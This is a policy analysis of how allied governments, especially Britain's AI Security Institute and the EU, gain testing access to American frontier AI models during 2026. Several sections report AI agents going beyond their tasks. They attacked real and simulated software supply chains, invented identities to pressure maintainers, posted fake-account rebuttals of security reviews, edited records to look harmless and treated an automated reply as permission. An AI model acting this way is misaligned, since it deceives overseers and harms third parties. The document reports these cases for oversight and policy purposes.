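Without published criteria, an ally that is refused access cannot tell whether it was refused for security or political reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, who warned that government involvement in choosing partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Washington's suspension of its technology deal with Britain had suggested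 that the same could happen to countries.

Washington is not known to have dropped any ally from a partner list that summer over an unrelated dispute, but the possibility alone could influence a government's decisions. If the European Commission were waiting for Mythos while considering a fine on an American technology company, it would have to wonder whether Washington would respond by withholding the model. An appeal would oblige officials to give a reason that the ally could dispute, though Washington could still refuse access.

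The administration has some grounds for keeping its discretion, because a hostile state could set up a company to meet published rules for partners. But Washington could publish the basic conditions, such as how partners must secure the model and what they may use it for, and still keep its tests and intelligence checks secret.

It could also name an office to receive applications. In August, Yicai reported that no single department or official was in charge of AI oversight, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were leading it together. Japan had asked Bessent for access to Mythos, the allies at Evian had turned to Lutnick, and Cairncross's office had helped to restrict GPT-5.6. If one of them refused a government, it could try another, and its chances would depend partly on which officials its ministers knew.

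## September to December 2026: the UK institute's early access withdrawn and restored

The summer's partner lists mainly determined who could use a model. In September 2026, American officials also tried to decide when the AI Security Institute (AISI) could test one.

### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners in Project Glasswing. AISI had not received it for pre-release testing. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* calls this the first time AISI had missed testing an Anthropic model before release. It cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI but had given it to similar organisations in the United States. In its announcement, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations".

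Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to the Bloomberg account in NDTV Profit. The company wrote in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to reach more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". American officials evidently had some say in who got the model, but this doesn't establish that they asked Anthropic to leave out AISI.

AISI had been testing the previous version, Mythos 5, only weeks before. In August it disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, carried out across several models, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened controls on internet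 access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reviewed its test design, and could resume most of the work.

AISI therefore probably couldn't have run its full set of cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 in September even if Anthropic had supplied the model. The incident might also have made Anthropic more cautious about AISI, but the reports on Mythos 5.1 do not give it as a reason, and Anthropic had disclosed similar failures in its own tests.

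OpenAI did submit its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI had tested the model before its public release began on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. British officials had told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The Astra test was evidence against such a shift, at least at the start of September.

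### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

AISI published its main findings on Astra on 28 September. It had tested whether the model, when given a security assignment, would attack software that the assignment did not cover. It looked particularly for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that others depend on, so that the malicious code reaches them from a source they trust.

AISI ran the tests entirely inside a simulation, so the model could not touch live systems, and had the model's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. When a security review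 correctly identified a problem, it posted comments from fake accounts disputing the finding.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

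The 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this for a customer, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation, because a model that notices it is in a simulation may behave differently than it would on real systems. After reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, AISI said only that it was "possible" that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

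Astra had done better in other testing. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks described in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, it received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Both results can be right, since a model may behave better across ordinary tasks and worse in one kind of security work. But someone who had seen only the larger simulation would have concluded that Astra was the safer model, which is a good argument for letting several institutions test a model with different methods.

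### The White House request

On 24 September, two days after President Trump met Prime Minister Andy Burnham at the United Nations, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays both accounts. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

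A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Asked to justify this, the official replied, "Because they're American companies", and added that it had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

It is hard to check whether the policy was as old as the official claimed. AISI had tested Astra before its release only weeks earlier, and had helped check the safeguards of Fable 5 before its June launch. This work fits a US-first policy if American testers had finished with both models by the time AISI received them. But if AISI worked on them at the same time as the Americans, as it did in 2024, the policy was new.

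The security argument resembles the one officials gave in June, when they wanted to harden American systems before letting foreigners use Anthropic's models. It applies less strongly to AISI, which looks for dangers and reports them to the developer, than to a foreign bank or spy agency that wants to use the model. But it has some basis, because AISI's August incident had shown that testers can lose control of an agent.

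Later reports made the request sound more forceful. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, and Bloomberg wrote that the administration had "told" them to. But none of these accounts mentions a licence requirement, a legal power or a penalty, all of which the June directive had, so "request" fits the evidence better. Anthropic still had good reason to comply, because the Commerce Department had threatened it with criminal penalties three months earlier. Politico reported that the company appeared to have agreed so far.

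The request was also only for a delay, since AISI could have the models once the American review was over. But no reported version of the request included a time limit. If the review lasted until the launch, AISI would miss pre-release testing, as it had with Mythos 5.1.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. In the passage quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI says that access was limited to American organisations. It adds that it spoke daily with companies including Anthropic and had long-standing arrangements to test models from the major developers. In that passage, AISI neither accuses Anthropic of singling out Britain nor mentions the White House.

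It is unclear whether Anthropic withheld another model that month. On 22 September it launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, Kelly counted two refusals within a month, which implies that the second model was Opus 5.5. But he offers no direct evidence that AISI had missed it, and Stan's account of the Politico report names only Mythos 5.1. Kelly may have inferred the second case from the timing of the launches. It is also unclear whether OpenAI withheld Sol or Luna. Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI has acknowledged missing.

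The cause of that omission is also uncertain. Butcher writes that the White House's instruction led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. That is plausible, but Politico's report came more than three weeks after the launch, and the published accounts give no date for the request. Anthropic may have acted on the request, or may have anticipated what officials wanted after its experience in June.

### The reversal in October

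On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to the Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access to their models without getting into trouble with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. Butcher, also relaying the Telegraph's story, says the change covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

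Narayan said publicly in London the next day that the government had spent several weeks working with the United States and the developers "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. He credited talks at the UN and a meeting of AI developers that King Charles had hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. He chose the word "retain" carefully, because ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1, as The Indian Express notes.

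Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Access to it was valuable because Google had said it would restrict the model to vetted cybersecurity experts. But Politico had reported a request to OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, so AISI's work on Argon doesn't show that either of those companies had resumed sending it unreleased models.

When Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, Narayan said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was very confident that AISI would be able to test "the latest generation of models", but did not say what would happen with the next generation.

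The administration has not publicly explained its change of mind. British lobbying may have worked, and Reuters saw signs that Trump was becoming less hostile to safety requirements in general. On 9 October his new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Alternatively, American testers may have finished with these models, in which case the US-first policy might still apply to the next ones.

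### What AISI has tested since

The best evidence of renewed access came on 1 December. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of a newer OpenAI model with its cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers do not get that version, so OpenAI must have given AISI special access.

AISI used a new simulated company network called Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike many such simulations, it had no deliberately planted weaknesses for the model to find, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The model started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems and gave it no hints.

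GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulated networks.

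The network was still easier to attack than that of a well-run company. It had automated protection on its machines but no security staff responding to alarms, and the testers had turned off one important Windows defence for technical reasons. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines before reaching protected services, but a misconfigured router let them skip that step. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to the AFP report in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better tools or a human helper could have improved the results, but the router fault helped the models, so it is hard to be sure that the overall estimate is conservative.

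The British government immediately used the findings in its advice to organisations. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations" and told them to revisit their risk assessments. He also warned against taking the test as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

However, the tests do not show that AISI has regained its early access. OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra by the time AISI published, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi, and AISI did not say in its summary when it received the model. AISI said it planned to run the same test on other companies' models but did not name them. There is no public evidence that it has since obtained Mythos 5.1 or any later Anthropic model.

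The two governments have not published any terms for the restored early access. No known document or statement to Parliament sets out which models AISI should receive, how long it may have them before launch, or whether American testers still go first. The restoration itself has been reported, and a minister has confirmed it in general terms.

### Britain's response

Before the reversal, Narayan was already arguing that testing was not enough. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reports Narayan's view that the risks had grown and that countries needed to strengthen their defences. This was sensible for a government that had just learned how easily it could lose access to a model, because better defences would help against any dangerous model, including one that AISI had never seen.

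Most of his October speech concerned those defences. He called a breach of Britain's own systems "likely, if not inevitable", citing an OpenAI agent that had broken into an Australian government website. The government's vulnerability-monitoring service had cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Narayan promised procedures for responding to incidents caused by AI agents, including ways to contain them and support the people affected.

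He also discussed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before Parliament. The Telegraph had expected him to announce amendments imposing stricter rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. In the speech, he promised only that the government would "explore strengthening" parts of the bill to protect services such as hospitals and utilities, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. Neither version would require an American developer to give AISI a model.

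Journalists asked Narayan whether British safeguards were futile while Washington wanted companies to regulate themselves. He replied that Britain would work with allies where they agreed and "go further" where it had to. Going further may be difficult if it displeases the US government, which can ask companies to stop sharing their models. Narayan also planned to argue that Britain should develop more of its own technology, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

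Burnham's main proposal was a global agreement on AI, which he pledged in September to seek through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" in drawing up a single set of principles and standards for frontier AI.

Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, quoting a letter in which AISI said it believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AISI also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham wanted the G20 to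 sign a "Manchester compact" at its November 2027 summit in Manchester.

IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the proposed compact's four principles. Humans should remain in control of AI systems, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should be able to assess how companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit from the technology. Burnham offered AISI's expertise for the independent assessments and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. AISI was to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

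The principle on independent assessment is the most relevant to September's dispute, but it doesn't specify that a foreign government's testers may see a model before release. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had addressed the issue more directly in late November, when he called for more international cooperation in testing new models, as Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports.

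The plan also needs the agreement of the United States, which is a G20 member. La Nación's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts Burnham's warnings with Trump's written remark in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report of early December, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the leaders met in November 2027. Developers had released several new frontier models in autumn 2026 alone, so AISI would have to negotiate access to many more before anyone signed a compact.

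## What each government can find out

The October reversal put AISI back among the few bodies that can examine an American model before its launch. Other allies must rely on legal powers, published tests, the companies' own accounts or whatever Washington chooses to tell them. The table compares what three governments and the EU could learn about a new model in December 2026. It uses Japan as the example of an ally without a testing partnership like Britain's because Japan's finance minister has publicly described the country's access.

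| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Agreements with five developers; the White House's voluntary framework | Voluntary agreements with developers | The AI Act; offers from companies | Glasswing membership, agreed with the US Treasury |
| Timing | Before release | Often before release, but not for Mythos 5.1 | After release; earlier access is in dispute | Eight weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview |
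| Safeguards removed | Often | For some models | Not known | Not known |
| Classified findings | Its own | Its own; no guarantee of American ones | No known access to American ones | No known access to American ones |
| Power to compel | None for testing, but it can restrict exports | None | Information and access, backed by fines | None known |
| Right to publish | CAISI's reports halted since June | Publishes, within developers' terms, and holds back sensitive results | May publicise some enforcement measures | Terms not known |

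Japan's ministries and banks joined Glasswing to look for flaws in their own software. That could show them weaknesses in their own systems, but not how Mythos behaved when somebody tried to misuse it. Their place was also insecure, because the June directive came only ten days after the finance minister's announcement.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

American agencies have the best access, at least formally, and CAISI used to publish some of what it learned. About a week after Trump signed the June executive order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies implemented the order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. The White House had also told CAISI to take down its May announcement about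 working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The story relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said CAISI was still testing models and working with other agencies.

Some officials saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over testing. They complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memorandum published the same week as the order named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. OpenAI defended CAISI and called for it to have more money and responsibility.

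The White House said it had finished the order's testing framework by the August deadline, but CAISI was still not publishing reports in November, according to the Associated Press story in La Nación. By then CAISI had no permanent director, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Outsiders can't judge which side is right without new reports.

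It is not publicly known whether CAISI still shares results privately with AISI. The 2024 memorandum gives Britain a channel for this, subject to the developers' contracts. Allies without such a channel lost more when the public reports stopped.

The halt also meant that the public learned of CAISI's favourable view of the safeguards on Fable 5 from a statement by Anthropic, not from the government. An ally that wanted to know what American testers thought of the model had to rely on the developer's account.

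Even the rules for American testing remain hard to obtain. The Information reported that ONCD withheld the key documents despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

### What other governments learn from AISI

AISI can't compel a company to supply a model, and its contracts with developers may limit what it can publish. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that its relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Those may not include every important model.

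However, AISI publishes a good deal, including an account of its worst known mistake. Its *Incident Report*, released in August, describes an evaluation that went wrong in late July. AISI was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, and had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access to download tools.

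On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. One agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It had researched the people who maintained the project and invented several identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code.

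AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and then reviewed them all. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs.

Those percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent. That agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, and accounts that later agents found and reused, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the agent believe it had to go beyond its task to solve the challenge. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

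Testers in Canada or Japan could use this account without having used Mythos 5 themselves. AISI advised other evaluators to justify internet access each time they allow it, monitor agents while they work, and check that a task can be solved in the intended way. Software maintainers could learn that an agent might invent people to vouch for its code, and that careful human review had stopped the attack. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* brought the story to a wider audience.

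The incident also shows why testers need to read the full record of what an agent did. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that earlier methods checked only the final answer and could miss a serious mistake along the way. A test that recorded only whether the agents had solved AISI's challenge would have missed all 19 actions.

Readers of a report still can't repeat the test or try the model on their own country's systems. They also depend on what AISI decides to release, and it withheld its biology results in both 2024 joint tests. AISI could not tell when the agents understood that they were acting on the real internet, so readers have no clear answer to that important question.

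### The EU's power to demand information

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the EU AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if it is investigating EU-wide risks. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can trigger such an investigation.

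The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. An earlier draft of the procedural rules also covered model weights and the computers that host the model, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. On paper, the Commission's powers go well beyond anything AISI can require.

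The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers of general-purpose AI models, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

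The European Commission sent AI companies two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed the requests to Euractiv but would not name the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

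These requests had legal force, although the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Mondaq says that a developer of a general-purpose model can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer. The title is slightly confusing because, under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request.

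In October Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent requests about security and external evaluation. They concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's break-ins at three other organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests Virkkunen mentioned may be the August ones described in more detail, since the subjects match. If the answers also fall short, Article 92 would allow the office to test the models itself.

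Little of what the EU learns this way reaches anyone else. A Japanese official, for example, can read AISI's incident report but not OpenAI's answers to the EU. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, the Commission says its rules have already forced developers to hand over information, but its spokesperson declined to give details.

### Why the EU may still have to wait for a release

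The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A developer could argue that an unreleased model falls outside the definition, so Article 92 doesn't apply to it. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, complained that current rules don't cover the research, testing or development phase.

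The Commission disagrees. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it could enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU's internal market. Even if he is right, that power would help the AI Office investigate an accident, but would not let it routinely examine every new model before launch.

A developer could also keep a model out of Europe. Mythos 5.1 went only to American organisations, so Anthropic could say it had never put the model on the European market. The Associated Press's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the EU can punish violations by cutting a company off from the European market, but this threat is weak when the company doesn't offer the model there.

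American law could also limit what the EU can find out. While the June directive was in force, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to show Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to the AI Office. A company choosing between a European fine and American criminal penalties would probably obey Washington. The EU eventually tested Mythos, but only months after the American export orders, and an unnamed EU official told AFP that the same problem could arise again.

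The Commission also has political reasons to use its powers carefully. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google in July under a different law, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price", according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The AI Office will also need staff who can use any access it wins. Before enforcement began, it had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU then announced another 38 posts, but AFP put the total at about 125 in October. The two totals may not cover the same staff.

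Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies, which would avoid some of the delay. A team based at OpenAI could follow a model's development instead of asking for access near the end. But the Commission would need the companies' consent or a clearer legal power, and American officials could object to both.

### How much time a US-first review leaves

The June executive order lets American agencies have a model for up to 30 days before its first release to trusted partners. If AISI has to wait for the American review to finish, each day of that review leaves AISI one less day for its own.

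The table shows how long AISI would have if a developer handed over a model exactly 30 days before that first release and AISI started testing as soon as the Americans finished. The last column adds a 13-day limited preview before the public launch, the same length as the GPT-5.6 preview in the summer.

| US review takes | Days left before first release to partners | Days left before public launch |
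|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 20 | 33 |
| 20 days | 10 | 23 |
| 30 days | 0 | 13 |

With 20 days, AISI could run its existing tests and investigate surprising results. In July, its agents' unsanctioned activity was over, and in the security team's logs, within four days. Long tasks need not take up much of the schedule, because testers can run many attempts at once if the developer provides enough computing capacity. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest simulated network took less than two days.

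Besides running the tests, staff have to connect the model to their tools (which took workarounds for o1 in 2024), check for faults and read what the agents did. In 10 days, AISI could probably manage its ready-made question sets, some simulated attacks and a short attempt to break the safeguards, but it would have little time to check anything unexpected.

The developer also needs time for repairs. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 was ready within the 18 days between the June order and the lifting of the controls. Negotiations took up some of that time, so the technical work may have been faster. If a similar repair took 18 days, AISI would have to report the flaw in the first two days of a 20-day test. With a 10-day test, the company would have to delay its release or go ahead with a known weakness.

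Some tests would not fit even into the 20 days. To measure how much a model helps a novice plan an attack, researchers have to recruit volunteers and compare those who use the model with those who don't, which usually takes weeks. New simulated networks have to be built in advance, since the hardest one took AISI five months. If AISI and the Americans tested in parallel, as they did in 2024, AISI would have all 30 days without shortening the American agencies' time.

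AISI's work would still be of some use if its test before release were shorter. RUSI warns against treating early access as inherently better, because companies admit that many of their tests are harmless stand-ins for real attacks and that results depend heavily on the tools around the model. AISI can keep testing after a public launch, when it can also see what real users have tried. Later testing of this kind does not help with a model like Mythos 5.1, which had no public launch.

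### The Medicare breach

Testing access doesn't guarantee that a government will hear promptly when a model causes trouble in its country. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not receive a report until 10 September, at least 72 days later. Medicare's security staff needed to know how the agent had got in, regardless of its score on a hacking test, because somebody else might use the same route.

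The European Commission heard about two other incidents sooner. Its officials said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's break-ins before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies had signed the EU's code of practice, and the Commission would gain the power to fine them within days.

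The comparison doesn't prove that European law made the difference. OpenAI may not have discovered the Medicare breach until long after June, which would explain some of the delay. But Australia's experience shows that a government can learn about an incident late even when it is the victim.

### System cards and private assessors

Every government can read a developer's system card, which describes a new model's tests and risks. The cards are free, and a foreign ministry usually gets them at the same time as everyone else. They can contain serious admissions. Weeks before AISI published its findings, OpenAI told the public that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber risk.

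The company still decides which tests to describe and how. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that even a regulator with access could miss important decisions, such as what the company counts as "safe", when it considers a test conclusive and when it stops looking for problems. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without telling companies how to make them. This would help allies compare companies' claims, but allies would still depend on the companies to describe their choices honestly.

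Private assessors offer a more independent view. METR, a non-profit in California, measures what models can do on their own. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for deception and hidden aims in models. They can test unreleased models if the developer agrees. AISI planned to ask METR to review its July incident, which would give outsiders some check on the government's testers as well as the companies.

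But assessors face the same basic problem as AISI. The Associated Press story notes that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promote independent evaluation, but their companies can limit the assessors' access and do without their work. Export controls like those in June could also end access for Apollo's London staff and METR's foreign employees.

Private assessors such as METR and Apollo can tell an ally a good deal about a model's behaviour, but they can't replace government testing. Government testers can use secret intelligence that private assessors lack, and AISI can pass urgent findings to the people who defend hospitals and power networks.

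### Whether secrecy makes allies safer

The reasons for keeping hacking tests secret also apply to detailed results, and every extra tester adds another place where something can go wrong. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a Commission spokesperson gave no specifics when Politico asked in May how the Commission would protect a model it received. AISI's July incident is stronger evidence for caution.

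None of this justifies stopping all public assessments. AISI described what the agents had done without publishing a usable attack, and it warned GitHub first so that the two could remove what the agents had left behind. CAISI could likewise publish its main conclusions and keep its methods classified. The Wall Street Journal's sources described a struggle over who would control testing, and did not attribute the halt to any misuse of CAISI's reports. Secrecy also gives little protection when an attacker can get the same ability from another model, as Anthropic said was possible with Kimi K2.7 in June.

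The claim that secrecy weakens allied defence is partly right. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used AISI's December findings to tell organisations to reconsider their risks, and an ally that reads the same report can give similar advice. But a bank can't learn from a test score which line of its software to repair. To find the line, it needs use access or a warning from somebody who has found the flaw. CAISI's silence therefore probably harms allied defences less than exclusion from Glasswing does.

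Losing a second check is the more serious problem, as the differing test results on Astra suggest. No government is known to have published an independent assessment of Mythos 5.1, because CAISI was not publishing, AISI did not have the model and the AI Office had no clear right to it.

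## Access agreements: precedents, proposals and signed texts

No government had promised Britain, the EU or any other ally a chance to test Mythos 5.1, so its absence broke no agreement. A government that wants a firmer footing next time has several old treaties to borrow from and several new proposals to consider. Whichever it chooses, the text would have to settle eight matters:

1. Which models it covers. A list of names goes out of date within months, so a general description works better, such as any model that the developer gives to American testers.
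2. Whether the ally may test the models, use them, or both.
3. When access begins, and whether the ally works alongside American testers or after them.
4. How the ally must protect a model, and who may handle it.
5. Whether the ally may pass on its findings, or its access, to another government or a bank.
6. What the ally may publish.
7. How much notice it gets before anyone withdraws access, and what grounds justify withdrawal.
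8. What it gives in return.

It also matters who signs an agreement, because private companies own the models. The American government can promise not to block a company that wants to share its model, but it can't hand over a model it doesn't own. If the agreement is a contract with the company, the government can override it with an export order, as it showed in June.

### Intelligence, nuclear and defence precedents

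Under the UKUSA agreement of March 1946, Britain and the United States exchange signals intelligence, meaning the foreign communications they intercept and what their analysts learn from them. The American signals intelligence agency, the NSA, called the agreement the continuing foundation of this cooperation in *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). The exchange covers raw traffic, code-breaking and translated messages. In a draft of November 1945 that the NSA has released, exchange was to be unrestricted except for anything a party asked to exclude.

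That default would suit test results. CAISI and AISI would send each other everything they found unless one of them asked for an exception, and developers would have to accept this in their testing contracts. It would do less for access to the models themselves, because the institutes only borrow the models they test, whereas the two governments owned the intercepts they exchanged in 1946.

Two intelligence boards signed UKUSA, and no court enforces it. It has presumably lasted because each side collects intelligence the other can't. The parties later extended it to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so an agreement between two countries can add members. Both sides agreed to tell no third party about it, and Britain's signals agency acknowledged it only in 2006, according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. That secrecy would be a bad thing to copy, since allies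 already complain that they can't see the rules for access to AI models.

The Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 creates firmer duties than any AI text so far, all of which describe the governments as "intending" to do things. It lets the two countries exchange nuclear materials, technology and information, including information on weapons and submarine propulsion, as the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact* explains. IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) quotes the 2014 version, which provided that the American government "shall transfer enriched uranium" to Britain.

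The transfer provisions used to expire every ten years or so. In 2024 the two governments removed the expiry date and made the provisions on naval propulsion reciprocal. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement*, they also updated the wording that protects shared information if the agreement ends, and confirmed that they would settle disagreements by consultation alone. Britain therefore cannot take a dispute to a tribunal, even in its closest technical partnership with the United States.

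A similar agreement for AI would be harder to write. The American government can arrange deliveries of enriched uranium, but it doesn't own Claude or GPT-6. Uranium also stays useful for decades, while a model may be outclassed within months. And once a shipment has reached Britain, the United States can't cut off access to it, as can happen with a hosted model. The nearest equivalent would be for a developer to hand over a model's weights, giving up the control that closed developers most want to keep.

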